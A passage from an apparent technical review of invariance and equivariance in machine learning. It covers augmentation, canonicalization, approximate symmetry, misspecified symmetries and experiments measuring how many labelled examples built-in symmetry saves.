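Full augmentation makes the training process symmetric, but it does not force any single network to be invariant, because a neural network has many equally good settings of its weights. If rotating the input has the same effect as rearranging the weights, and the random initial weights are as likely before the rearrangement as after it, then the average prediction over all random starts is exactly equivariant. Training enough networks to estimate that average takes a lot of compute.

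Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, study a substitute that needs less computation. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting, and its prediction is the mean over networks drawn from that distribution. Training adjusts the distribution, usually within a simple family such as independent Gaussians, to fit the labels while staying close to an initial distribution, the prior. They prove that, under mild conditions, full augmentation with a finite group keeps the distribution invariant throughout training if it starts out invariant. The mean prediction is then exactly equivariant. In practice, one averages over T sampled networks, which leaves an error that shrinks as 1/√T.

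They tested the theory on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. As the number of original images rose from 500 to 50,000, the measured departure from equivariance fell from 0.057 to 0.033 with an invariant prior and from 0.088 to 0.035 with a non-invariant one. The choice of prior therefore mattered much less with 50,000 images than with 500.

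A variant with 5,000 images started with a network a quarter of the usual width and widened it by adding rotated copies of every filter. The widened network was 80.4% accurate, compared with 79.0% for plain augmentation. Its predictions for a picture matched the most common prediction across the four rotations 96.3% of the time, compared with 92.7% for plain augmentation. Both networks trained on augmented data, so the comparison does not show how many labels augmentation itself saves. The guarantee also depends on the optimiser, because plain gradient descent preserves the symmetry but a variant of Adam does not.

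### Choosing a standard pose

Canonicalization avoids both the copies and the averaging, and its predictions are always exactly invariant. How many labels it saves depends on the choice of standard pose. Sverdlov and colleagues compare the choices through the covering number of the set of inputs that the model has to handle. For an ordinary model this is the whole input space. For a canonicalized model it is the set of standard poses, and for an invariant or group-averaged model it is the quotient space. They prove that

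N(quotient space) ≤ N(standard poses) ≤ N(input space),

where N is the covering number at any fixed radius. The inequality on the right holds because the standard poses are a subset of the inputs. For the one on the left, two standard poses are always at least as far apart as their orbits, so any set of balls that covers the poses gives an equally large set that covers the orbits. The guarantee for a canonicalized model is therefore at best as good as that for an invariant model and at worst no better than that for an ordinary one.

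A canonicalization reaches the best case if it preserves the distances between orbits. Centring a set of points and sorting a list of plain numbers whose order is a nuisance both do this. Preserving distances requires continuity, and many natural rules are not continuous. For example, a rule might shift a four-entry list cyclically so that its largest entry comes first. Then (1, 0.99, 0, 0) stays where it is, but (0.99, 1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0.99). The two inputs were 0.014 apart, but their standard poses are 1.4 apart. A label for the first is then little help in predicting the second, so the learner may need examples of both poses, which canonicalization was supposed to prevent.

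Sverdlov and colleagues prove that a jump of this kind can cancel the whole benefit. If the standard poses near some input approach |G| different limits, there is a set of inputs on which canonicalization does not reduce the covering number. That set is a worst case, so they also examine all sets of n points in a unit cube. The usual standard order for points is lexicographic, which sorts them by the first coordinate and breaks ties by the second. If the points lie almost on a vertical line, tiny horizontal movements can reorder the whole list. At a radius of ¼ in the plane, the covering number after lexicographic sorting is at least 2^(n+1). For 50 points this is about 2 × 10¹⁵, while 23,426 balls are enough to cover the quotient space.

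No continuous method can put points in two or more dimensions into a standard order, but some discontinuous methods are better than others. A Hilbert curve winds through a square so that places close together along the curve are also close together in the square. Sorting points by their position along the curve gives a covering number that grows only polynomially with n. Sverdlov and colleagues present this as the first theoretical justification for the use of Hilbert sorting in Point Transformer V3, a leading network for 3D point data. However, the constants in their bound are large. At a radius of ¼ in the plane, the bound falls below the minimum for lexicographic sorting only when there are more than about 420 points.

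The same ranking appeared in their experiments. On ModelNet40, a set of 3D objects in 40 categories, an ordinary fully connected network classified 44.1% of test objects correctly. Lexicographic sorting raised this to 69.2% and Hilbert sorting to 74.2%. DeepSets, which is invariant to the order of the points because it applies one function to every point and pools the results, reached 75.5%. In another test, they rotated each object to line up its main axes with the coordinate axes, which leaves the sign of each axis ambiguous and so allows eight combinations. Averaging over the eight gave 76.0% accuracy, augmentation and a fixed rule for the signs both gave 74.2%, and ignoring the ambiguity gave 72.9%.

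The ranking concerns upper bounds on the gap between training error and expected error, and it assumes the models are equally smooth. An invariant model may be harder to fit to the target. Sverdlov and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Tahmasebi and Jegelka that, in some settings, canonicalized models approximate the target better than group-averaged ones and can therefore have a lower expected error when there are many examples.

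### Exact invariance under a large group

Averaging over every ordering of a long list is impossible in practice. The method in *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* needs only a set of transformations that generates the group. For the orderings of d items, swapping the first two items and cyclically shifting the list by one place are enough.

Invariance under each transformation gives linear equations for the coefficients of the fitted function. For example, a quadratic function of a four-entry list has one coefficient for each of the six products of two different entries. Invariance under all reorderings requires these six coefficients to be equal, so the method replaces each with their mean. With 30 entries, there are 435 such coefficients, compared with 2.7 × 10³² orderings.

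The general method estimates the coefficient of each basis function as the mean, over the training examples, of the label times the function's value. It keeps only the smoothest basis functions and then moves the coefficients to the nearest solution of the equations. If the target has as many derivatives as the input has dimensions, the running time grows like n·(log |G|)³ + n^(4/3), whereas a standard solver for ordinary kernel ridge regression takes time of order n³. The first figure leaves out the time needed to evaluate the basis functions and work out how the transformations act on them. This omission is reasonable for spheres and low-degree polynomials but may not be for other spaces.

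Moving to the nearest invariant function has the same effect as averaging the fitted function over the whole group, so the method is a fast form of output averaging. Like output averaging, it removes noise from the coefficients it has kept but cannot supply those it left out. Under the theorem, the method keeps about n^(1/3) coefficients in this case, as many as for a problem without symmetry, so the guarantee includes no |G|-fold saving. To achieve that saving in the limit, the method would have to start with about (n·|G|)^(1/3) coefficients, which is more than 10¹² for 10,000 examples and the orderings of 30 items.

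For infinite groups, the later algorithm by Soleymani and colleagues relies on random choices. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can work without them.

### Approximate invariance is much cheaper

Many applications only need predictions that hardly change under the nuisance transformations. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, compare how much averaging approximate and exact symmetry require. They treat the model as a black box and allow only a weighted average of its outputs on transformed inputs, with weights that sum to 1 and are the same for every input. They define averaging complexity as the number of transformations with a non-zero weight.

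The number of transformations a learner must average over to get exact invariance depends on how rich the class of functions is. For linear functions of d entries, averaging over the d cyclic shifts gives exact invariance under all d! reorderings, because the result depends only on the mean of the entries. But Tahmasebi and Weber prove that for polynomials of sufficiently high degree, exact invariance requires averaging over the entire group. For reorderings, a degree of d(d + 1)/2 − 1 is high enough.

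Approximate invariance allows predictions to vary somewhat within an orbit. This variation is the mean squared difference between the predictions for x and gx, over random inputs x and random transformations g. It must fall to a fraction ε of its original value. For any class of functions, at most (8/3)(log |G|)/ε transformations are enough. For the orderings of 30 items, reducing the variation to a tenth takes at most about 2,000 transformations.

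Averaging a single predictor over m randomly drawn transformations reduces the mean square of f⊥ to 1/m of its value on average, because the contributions of independent transformations are uncorrelated. This holds for a group of any size. The factor log |G| comes from requiring a guarantee that covers every function in the class at once. In the linear regression with 30 weights and 100 examples, averaging over ten random reorderings would lower the excess error from 0.43 to about 0.06 of the noise variance, and averaging over all 2.7 × 10³² would lower it to 0.01. Output averaging can therefore provide most of its label savings with very little computation.

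Exact invariance takes a lot of computation only when it comes from averaging a black-box function. DeepSets is exactly invariant to order after a single pass over the points, and the polynomial-time method avoids the lower bound by working on the coefficients.

A small random sample can also replace the full group in augmentation. In *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) draw a set of transformations once before training and use it at every step. They prove that, for sufficiently regular models, on the order of (log |G|)/ε² transformations are enough for gradient descent to reach a point where the slope of the fully augmented training error is at most ε. The standard guarantee for drawing new transformations at every step requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ draws.

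In their test, a model had to learn the sum of six numbers from 128 examples, each sorted in increasing order, and then predict the sum for all 720 orderings. With 64 fixed orderings, its test error stayed close to that of full augmentation, and the error was much lower with 16 orderings than with four. The researchers count only the transformations they draw, but using 64 fixed orderings for 500 steps takes 32,000 passes over the transformed training set, compared with 500 when each step uses one new ordering. The method is therefore more efficient when valid transformations are hard to find than when they are easy to generate. The theorem concerns the training error and does not show how many labels the method saves.

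### Few examples, many steps

In the high-dimensional theory of Ghosh and colleagues, invariance under cyclic shifts reduces the number of examples needed but not the training time. Under an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent, learning the quadratic part of a target takes a time of about d² whether or not the kernel is invariant.

The gap can be far wider. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) studies it using statistical queries. In this model, the learner sees only the averages over the data that it requests, such as the mean of the label times some function of the input, and receives each one only to within a tolerance τ. The gradient of the squared error is made up of such averages, so gradient descent also can't learn a task that requires too many queries. Lower bounds on the number of queries usually come from finding a large set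 of possible targets that are almost uncorrelated with one another, and building in a symmetry does not always remove such sets.

For example, let each input be a pair of lists, each with 100 random signs, and let the nuisance transformation swap the two lists. A rule picks a set of positions and multiplies together all the entries of both lists at those positions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, or about 10³⁰, and all of them are invariant under the swap. Each labelled example gives one linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown set of positions. With 110 examples, Gaussian elimination finds the set about 99.9% of the time.

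The same task is infeasible for a learner that uses statistical queries. Any two of the rules are uncorrelated, so a bounded function can have a correlation above 0.01 with at most 10,000 of them. Estimating an average to within 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 examples, and the result will almost always be indistinguishable from zero. Each such result excludes at most 10,000 of the 10³⁰ rules, so finding the right one takes on the order of 10²⁶ queries.

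## When the assumed invariance is wrong or only approximate

A printed 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a half-turn is not a nuisance transformation for a program that reads digits. A classifier that is invariant to half-turns will confuse the two digits however much data it is trained on.

Suppose all ten digits are equally common and an upside-down 6 is identical to a 9. A rotation-invariant classifier must give each 6 and its matching 9 the same label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. Sixes and nines make up 20% of the inputs, so the classifier errs on at least 10% of all inputs, however many examples it trained on.

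Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, tested a network invariant to quarter-turns and mirror flips on printed digits. It misclassified 7.5% of them, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary convolutional network. The error would be about 10% if the network could not tell sixes from nines at all, and it is probably lower because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. Accuracy was 63% on sixes and 76% on nines, while on the other eight digits the invariant network did about as well as the ordinary one or better. On handwritten digits, invariance to mirror flips also reduced accuracy. A flipped 2 can look like a 5, and the invariant network's accuracy on twos was 91.8%, compared with 98.6% for the ordinary network.

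### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang and colleagues classify each pair of an input x and a transformation g, using terms from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022). Equivariance is correct for a pair if gx can also occur in the data and has the label that the model's symmetry implies. It is incorrect if gx can occur but has a different label, and extrinsic if gx never occurs. For images of digits rotated by a half-turn, a 0 is a correct case, a 6 is incorrect because it becomes a 9, and a 4 is extrinsic because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

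The incorrect pairs determine how accurate an invariant classifier can be. The classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the orbit's most probable label, and it is wrong wherever the true label differs. The total probability of these other labels, summed over all orbits, is a lower bound on the error. A classifier that can represent every invariant function can reach this bound.

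For example, let the label of a four-entry list of zeros and ones be its first entry, with all sixteen lists equally likely. Under cyclic shifts, the orbit of (1,0,0,0) contains one list with label 1 and three with label 0, so an invariant classifier, which must give all four the same label, gets at least one wrong. The minimum is two errors for the orbit of (1,1,0,0), one each for the orbits of (1,0,1,0) and (1,1,1,0), and none for the two constant lists. An invariant classifier therefore misclassifies at least 5 of the 16 lists, or about 31%.

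In regression with squared error, the best single prediction for an orbit is the average of the target over it, so an invariant model's error on that orbit is at least the target's variance there. In the same example, the best invariant prediction is the fraction of ones in the list, and its mean squared error is 3/16. The lower bound in Elesedy's thesis assumes that the input distribution is invariant, but the one proved by Wang and colleagues does not. They also prove a version for equivariant models. If the transformations of the output preserve lengths, the lower bound on an orbit is the variance of the labels after undoing the transformation on each one.

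Researchers tested the bound on a robot that performed a mixture of stacking and sorting tasks. The network that controlled the robot was equivariant to a left-right flip, so mirroring the scene mirrored the robot's action. This is correct for stacking a triangle on a cube but not for sorting, where the robot must always push the red cube left and the yellow triangle right. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, the bound limits the success rate to 0.5 + 0.5c, or 80% when c is 0.6. The measured success rates stayed close to this limit as the researchers varied c.

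### Transformed inputs that never occur

If every transformation that changes an input turns it into something that cannot occur in the data, no orbit contains two possible inputs with different labels. The lower bound on error is then zero, and an unrestricted invariant class still contains a perfect classifier. The 2022 paper suggests that an extrinsic symmetry like this may help a network learn. However, Lawrence and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that rotation equivariance improved performance on handwritten digits only when the digits had been artificially rotated.

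An extrinsic symmetry can also make a task much harder. In Wang and colleagues' smallest example, four points in three dimensions have yes-or-no labels that depend only on the sign of the third coordinate. Flipping that sign produces points that never occur. A linear rule that is invariant to the flip must give the third coordinate zero weight. In the other two coordinates, the points lie at the corners of a square with matching labels at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate the two labels.

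A larger example has two classes on interleaved spirals, one spiral high up and the other low down. An ordinary network can separate them with a horizontal plane, but a network that is invariant to flipping the vertical axis has to follow the winding gap between the spirals. Although the inputs of the two classes are far apart, their orbits are close together, so the target changes steeply from one orbit to the next and is harder to learn. As the researchers raised the proportion of such data, the invariant network's success rate fell and the ordinary network's rose.

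They found the same effect in robot sorting after painting the two sides of the table in different sets of grey shades, so that a mirrored scene never occurred. The flip-equivariant network could now tell left from right, but only by learning the shades. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network.

### The sample size at which a wrong constraint stops paying

A wrong constraint still reduces the number of coefficients to estimate, so with few examples it can do more good than harm. Linear regression gives the point where this changes. Suppose the unconstrained learner has d weights, the constrained learner has d₀, and the noise variance is σ². Let b² be the mean square of the part of the target that the constraint rules out. With a large number n of examples, the excess errors are about

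- σ²d/n without the constraint,
- b² + σ²d₀/n with it.

The two are equal at

n* = σ²(d − d₀)/b².

Although its assumption is false, the constrained learner is more accurate than the unconstrained one until the number of labelled examples exceeds n*. For 30 weights and invariance under cyclic shifts, d − d₀ is 29, so n* is 2,900 if b² is 1% of the noise variance. Halving b, the size of the violation, quadruples n*.

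*The Symmetry Budget* (Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) checks this formula in simulations. The inputs and outputs are lists of d numbers, so an unconstrained linear map has d² weights, while one equivariant under cyclic shifts has d. The target is an equivariant map of size 1 plus a non-equivariant part of size ε, which gives n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε². The simulations use d = 12 and σ = 0.5.

| Size of the non-equivariant part, ε | Predicted n* | Measured n* |
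|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13,200 | 13,849 |
| 0.1 | 3,300 | 3,357 |
| 0.4 | 206 | 224 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 70 |

Most of the gap in the last row comes from using n in the formula in place of the exact least-squares term n − d − 1, which matters when n is small. Small non-linear networks behaved similarly. With ε = 0.4, the equivariant network was more accurate with 800 examples but less accurate with 3,200. With ε = 0.1, it was more accurate at every training-set size tested.

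Mohammad and colleagues prove that, in the two-term formula, enforcing only part of a partly broken symmetry is never the best choice on average if the non-equivariant part of the target points in a random direction. Full equivariance removes 132 of the 144 weights. Enforcing equivariance only under a shift by six places removes 72, which is 55% of the saving, and on average incurs 55% of the bias. Saving and bias stay in proportion for every subgroup, so either full equivariance or none is best. In all 60 combinations of ε and n that they simulated, one of these two extremes had the lowest error.

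A partial constraint helps when the target is nearly equivariant under a smaller group. In another simulation, the target was close to equivariant under shifts by multiples of three places but further from equivariant under single shifts. According to the formula, full equivariance is best up to about 49 examples, the smaller group from there to about 4,200, and no constraint beyond that. In the simulation, the best choice changed in the same order and at sample sizes consistent with the formula.

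*Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) covers the trade-off for much more general classes of functions. Petrache and Trivedi fix a tolerance and pick out the transformations that change no function in the class by more than this tolerance. These transformations need not form a group. If they make up a fraction λ of the full set of transformations, and n is the number of labelled examples, the bound on total error has a sampling term that shrinks as λn grows and an approximation term that grows with λ. With zero tolerance, a single value of λ minimises the bound, and this value falls as n rises.

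Petrache and Trivedi present this as confirmation that a model does best when its symmetry matches that of the data. The bound is too coarse to establish that, because its approximation term depends on how steep the target is, not on how close it is to being invariant. If the target is exactly invariant, full invariance adds no approximation error, but the bound can still be lowest at a smaller λ.

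### Experiments that break a symmetry by degrees

A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, simulated motion in a round, bowl-shaped potential, then made the bowl gradually steeper in one direction, which breaks its rotational symmetry. The networks were trained on a narrow range of orientations and tested around the full circle. With the round bowl, an ordinary network's error on unseen orientations was 68 to 320 times that of a rotation-equivariant network. The equivariant network's error rose smoothly as the symmetry broke, and the ordinary network became more accurate at a measured symmetry defect between about 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the random seed.

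In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026), the same researcher tested every combination of five strengths of symmetry breaking and five training-set sizes. The environment moved clouds of points in three dimensions, and the symmetry-breaking term squeezed every cloud along one fixed axis. On unseen orientations, the equivariant network was more accurate in at least 24 of the 25 combinations. The other was close to a tie, with the ordinary network ahead over five runs and the equivariant network ahead over ten. The errors below are scaled so that predicting no movement has an error of 1.

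| Strength of the break | Training examples | Equivariant network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 512 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 256 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 512 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

No single combination is statistically significant, because the test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five runs. The evidence is the consistent direction of the results across the grid. In the last two rows, neither network is much better than predicting no motion.

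The two-term formula assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, which is not true in either study. More examples from the training range need not reduce an ordinary network's error on orientations it has not seen. With the symmetry intact, that error rose from 1.70 to 2.25 as the training set grew. The equivariant network therefore has the higher error only if the bias from the broken symmetry exceeds the ordinary network's extrapolation error.

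This probably explains why the results differ. In the point-cloud study, the ordinary network extrapolated so badly that it still did worse than a network with a large bias. Motion in a bowl is a simpler problem, and the ordinary network may have extrapolated well enough to do better than a network with a small bias. The two studies also measure the break on different scales, so a defect of 0.06 in the first is not directly comparable to a strength of 0.8 in the second.

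Within the training orientations, the ordinary network did better than the equivariant one from 32 examples onward, however strongly the symmetry was broken. It did better even when the symmetry was exact, so bias from a wrong assumption cannot explain that result. But the ordinary network had more than seven times as many weights and fitted the training range better. When Wang trained it on clouds in all orientations, with the symmetry intact, its error started above the equivariant network's and fell below it as the training set grew. The equivariant network's advantage therefore depended on orientations being missing from the training data.

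### Nuisances that form no group

Many real nuisances do not form a group because they cannot be undone. Rotation in depth was one example, and occlusion is another. If a hand hides part of a cup, no operation on the picture can recover that part. Some lighting changes are reversible, such as multiplying every brightness value by a positive constant, as long as no pixel reaches the maximum. Moving the lamp is not reversible from the picture alone, because it casts new shadows that depend on the object's shape.

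Exact invariance to small deformations fails in a different way, because many small deformations in a row can add up to a large one. Closing the top of a handwritten 4 in tiny steps turns it into a 9, so a function that is exactly invariant to every tiny step must give the 4 and the 9 the same output. Exact invariance to occlusion is even more restrictive. Any two pictures become identical when the same object covers them completely, so a function invariant to any amount of occlusion must be constant.

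A weaker property is more realistic, namely that the target changes little under a small transformation. Averaging over a limited set of transformations produces functions of this kind. For example, average a function over all shifts of up to ten places in either direction, which gives 21 terms. Shifting the input by one place replaces only one of these terms. If the original function takes values between −1 and 1, the average changes by at most 2/21, or about 0.095. A shift by five places can change it by five times as much. (The localization condition addresses a related problem, in which a limited range of shifts cuts off part of the response.)

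### Smoothness in place of invariance

Bietti and colleagues call this weaker property geometric stability. They consider a set of reorderings of a list's entries, which must contain the inverse of each member but need not be a group. They assume that the target is a function averaged over this set, with weights that add up to 1. The learner uses a kernel averaged over the same set with the same weights.

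Averaging over a group of transformations either keeps a component of a function whole or deletes it, whereas averaging over a limited set mostly weakens components. For example, averaging a linear function of a list of 30 entries over shifts by −1, 0 and 1 places keeps 98.5% of the function's size if its weights form a wave with one cycle. With five cycles it keeps two thirds, and with ten cycles it keeps nothing.

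This partial weakening reduces the saving in labelled examples. Let ν now be the largest average of these factors at any degree above the cut-off. For a group, ν is the invariant fraction used earlier, and the number of examples needed falls by a factor of 1/ν. For a general set, Bietti and colleagues prove a reduction by a factor of only (1/ν)^(1/α), where α is greater than 1 and measures how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. With ν = 1/100, the factor is 100 for a group, but for a general set it is 66 when α = 1.1 and 10 when α = 2.

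This is because the harmonics can be weakened in different ways that give the same average. If the average is 1/100, it could be that only one harmonic in a hundred survives, at full strength, and the learner has a hundredth as many coefficients to estimate. Or all of them could survive at 1% strength, with many still large enough to need estimating. The comparison with the ordinary kernel is also less straightforward than it was for groups, because the two kernels no longer approximate the target equally well. The result compares upper bounds, and the ordinary kernel's bound may have a smaller constant.

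The set of transformations can be far larger than a group of shifts. Bietti and colleagues model a small deformation as a reordering that roughly preserves the distances between entries. In the smallest such model that allows more than shifts, neighbouring entries may swap places or end up as far as three places apart. A list of d entries then has at least about 1.714^d allowed reorderings. For 30 entries that is more than ten million, compared with 30 cyclic shifts. The limiting factor by which invariance reduces the number of examples needed also grows exponentially with d.

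As with groups, this gain does not remove the curse of dimensionality. The theory also models deformations as local reorderings of pixels, which preserve the length of the image as a vector, whereas a real stretch changes it. Petrache and Trivedi's bounds cover other kinds of transformation, but only reversible ones. Neither theory therefore applies to occlusion or rotation in depth.

### Relaxed and learned symmetries

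A learner can also penalise the non-invariant part of its predictor instead of forbidding it. In the regression example, let v = σ²(d − d₀)/n be the error that comes from estimating this part. If the learner multiplies its estimate of the part by a factor a between 0 and 1, the error becomes

a²v + (1 − a)²b².

Setting a = 1 gives the unconstrained learner, with error v, and a = 0 gives the constrained one, with error b². The best factor is b²/(b² + v), which gives an error of b²v/(b² + v), smaller than that of either learner. At n*, where v = b², it is half the error of either. This does not conflict with the finding of Mohammad and colleagues about partial constraints, because enforcing a subgroup removes some directions completely and leaves the others unchanged, while a penalty shrinks all of them.

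The best factor is hard to choose because it depends on n and on b, which the learner does not know. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, a penalty of fixed strength p gives a factor a of about 1/(1 + p) at every sample size. The penalty helps only up to n*(1 + a)/(1 − a) examples, which is 3n* for p = 1. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) reports this pattern for a penalty on predictions that vary within an orbit. The benefit shrank as the number of examples grew, and the penalty eventually did harm.

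Another way to relax a symmetry is to give the model the information that invariance would discard. In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) built a network whose constraints they could switch on and off, and tested it on molecules, 3D shapes and human motion. The more constrained versions did better when the symmetry matched the task, and enlarging the less constrained versions did not fully close the gap. Giving the network each object's orientation consistently improved the results. This makes sense when all objects in a collection stand the same way up, because a strictly rotation-invariant network cannot use that fact. Feeding in coordinates as plain numbers, which breaks equivariance, helped only on some tasks.

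The right symmetry may also differ from one input to the next. A round plate photographed at an angle appears as an ellipse. Stretching the ellipse into a circle, rotating it and squashing it back leaves it unchanged, but rotating the picture alone does not. *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry* (Tan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to remove noise and rain from photographs and to sharpen them. For each image, a small auxiliary network predicts three numbers that define a distorted version of the rotation group, and the main network is equivariant to that version. This method consistently did better than both ordinary and strictly equivariant networks.

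Tan and colleagues also propose a way to measure how symmetric a dataset is. They compute a score for each image, such as its roughness, and check how much the average score changes when they transform every image. They prove that the equivariance error of the best restoration method is at most on the order of this change plus an error from the pixel grid. The measure depends heavily on the choice of score. For example, if rotation never changes an image's score, every dataset counts as perfectly symmetric under rotation.

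Some methods search for a symmetry instead of starting with a specified one. A method that Wang reports starts from unstructured 3 × 3 matrices and adjusts them by gradient descent, whereas the algorithm of Soleymani and colleagues searches within a known finite group. The method Wang reports recovered all three independent rotations when the modelled system had full rotational symmetry, and only the rotation about the remaining axis when that symmetry was broken. Training an ordinary predictor to respect the discovered symmetry closed more than half of its gap to the equivariant network on unseen orientations.

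## Whether trained networks show the predicted saving

The |G|-fold saving in labelled examples is a theorem about kernel methods in the limit of many examples. Practical networks have finite width and train for a limited number of steps, so experiments are needed to find out whether they save as much. Measuring the saving requires training networks with and without the invariance on sets of many sizes and comparing the sizes at which they reach the same error. Most comparisons instead fix the number of examples and report which network is more accurate. They don't measure how many labels invariance saves, because a gap of five percentage points could correspond to twice as many examples or a hundred times as many.

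### Varying the size of the group

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tests for the predicted saving on an artificial task in which the size of the group can be chosen. Each input is a point in a ring around the origin, and its label is "yes" if cos(nθ) is positive, where θ is the point's angle. The ring therefore has 2n equal sectors with alternating labels. Rotations by multiples of 1/n of a full turn change no labels, and they form a group of n elements.

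Every network had 1,185 weights. The invariant network processes all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs. Adly trained on sets that doubled in size from 50 to 6,400 points, and recorded the smallest size at which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.

| Group size n | Invariant network | Ordinary network | Network averaged over wrong angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
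| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | never |

The invariant network needs more examples as n grows, even though its predicted saving also grows, because the task gets harder, going from two wide sectors at n = 1 to 24 narrow ones at n = 12. If the added difficulty multiplies both networks' requirements by the same factor, it cancels in their ratio, so Adly measured how that ratio grows with n. Theory predicts a ratio of n, which gives a slope of 1 on log-log axes. The measured slope was 1.28, and the ratio at n = 12 was 16.

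The estimated slope of 1.28 rests on only seven ratios, each a power of two because the training sets double in size. Resampling the seven group sizes gives a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.05. Adly lists a wider interval, from −0.63 to 1.72, as the primary one because it also allows for differences between runs. That interval includes zero, but it comes from a smaller replication with new random seeds, in which the slope was only about 0.5, so it is not really an interval for the 1.28 estimate. At n = 12 in that replication, the ordinary network needed only twice as many examples as the invariant one.

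The slope in the replication also depended on the accuracy required, falling from 0.96 for a target of 70% to 0.14 for a target of 85%. A further run with more closely spaced training sizes gave a slope of −0.82, but the interval, from −4.82 to 1.71, is too wide to be informative. The invariant network never needed more examples than the ordinary one in the main experiment or the replication, which is good evidence of a saving on this task, but there is little evidence that the saving is proportional to n.

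### The wrong rotations and the augmented network

Adly tested whether averaging helps for reasons unrelated to symmetry, such as smoothing the network's output, by averaging a network over n rotations by multiples of 0.7 times the correct angle. For every n from 3 to 8, the averaged network needed at least four times as many examples as the ordinary network, and at n = 12 it never reached 80%. A penalty on large weights did not reproduce the saving either.

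Adly summarises the results for the wrong angles with a slope of −0.77, with an interval from −1.93 to 1.48. The interval includes zero, but the slope measures how fast the harm grows with n, not how large it is. The counts in the table are stronger evidence that the wrong rotations were worse than no constraint.

A short calculation suggests why. These rotations do not form a group, so averaging over them weakens the wave cos(nθ) without removing it. The wave keeps 59% of its strength at n = 2, where the wrong angles did no harm, but only 10% to 18% at the larger values of n. At those larger values, the network can still express the right rule, but the wave must be five to ten times as strong before averaging.

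Another network trained on all n copies of each point but predicted from a single copy. In the main experiment, it did not reach 80% for any n of 3 or more. In the replication, Adly also averaged the network's outputs over the rotations at test time, and it then matched the invariant network exactly after every pass through the data.

The exact match follows from how this network was trained. The procedure averaged the outputs for the n copies and compared only the average with the label, which is also how the invariant network is trained. The individual outputs could therefore be wrong as long as their average was right. Ordinary augmentation compares each copy's output with the label separately, so this network's failure at test time does not show that ordinary augmentation would fail.

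Needing fewer examples does not save computing time, because the invariant network processes n copies of each one. If it needs 1/n as many examples, it reaches the target with about the same total computation.

### When each label is a simulation

Lilja and Tassin (2026), in *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering*, measured the saving on an optics problem where every label requires a computationally demanding simulation. A network receives twelve numbers describing the shape of a hole that repeats across a thin slab, and predicts how the slab transmits polarised light. Rotating the hole by 60 degrees or reflecting it changes the transmitted light in a known way, so the correct function is equivariant under a group of twelve transformations.

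An ordinary network needed roughly ten times as many simulations as an equivariant one to reach the same error, close to the group's 12 transformations. Augmentation did nearly as well as equivariance, though the equivariant network was slightly better on large training sets. The two methods differed more on symmetric designs. If the hole is its own mirror image, one output must be zero, and only the equivariant network predicted exactly zero.

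In a second problem, the input was a grating described by a row of 32 cells, each filled or empty. Shifts by whole cells, with and without a reflection, make 64 transformations, and using this symmetry reduced the number of labelled examples needed by a factor of roughly 20. The equivariant network had the lowest error at every training size. Its advantage was largest with many examples, though it would be expected to shrink if the symmetry only made up for missing data. Lilja and Tassin think the equivariant network did better partly because it was easier to train, and that the ordinary convolutional network suffered from unsuitable features such as padding with zeros at the borders. Some of the difference between the two networks is therefore probably not due to the symmetry itself.

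### Photographs that are nearly always upright

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, modified ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, to make its internal features equivariant under quarter-turns. They compared its final accuracy with that of the original network on nine image datasets with 3,300 to 262,000 training images each. Without pre-training, the modified network was more accurate on all nine, by 10.3 percentage points on average, with a sixth of the weights.

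This tests more than invariance, because the final layer received the features for the four orientations separately and could detect a picture's orientation from them. A fully invariant version gained only 5.3 points over the ordinary network, and on photographs of scenes it was 8 points worse. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points on average.

The gain did not depend on whether the images occur in all orientations. It was 27.9 points for photographs of aircraft, which had the most consistent orientation of the nine collections, and 1.9 points for microscope images of tissue, which have no preferred orientation. This is unexpected given the theorems that assume every member of an orbit is equally likely. However, the tissue collection is also by far the largest, which may explain its small gain.

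Across the nine collections, the gain shrank by 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. Hölzl and colleagues convert this into a roughly 11-fold saving in data. That figure is hard to interpret as labels saved, because the line compares different tasks instead of subsets of one task. It is also nearly three times the number of quarter-turns, so something besides removing rotations probably contributes. For example, the ordinary network may be too large for such small training sets. When the researchers started from a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain dropped from 11.8 to 4.8 points.

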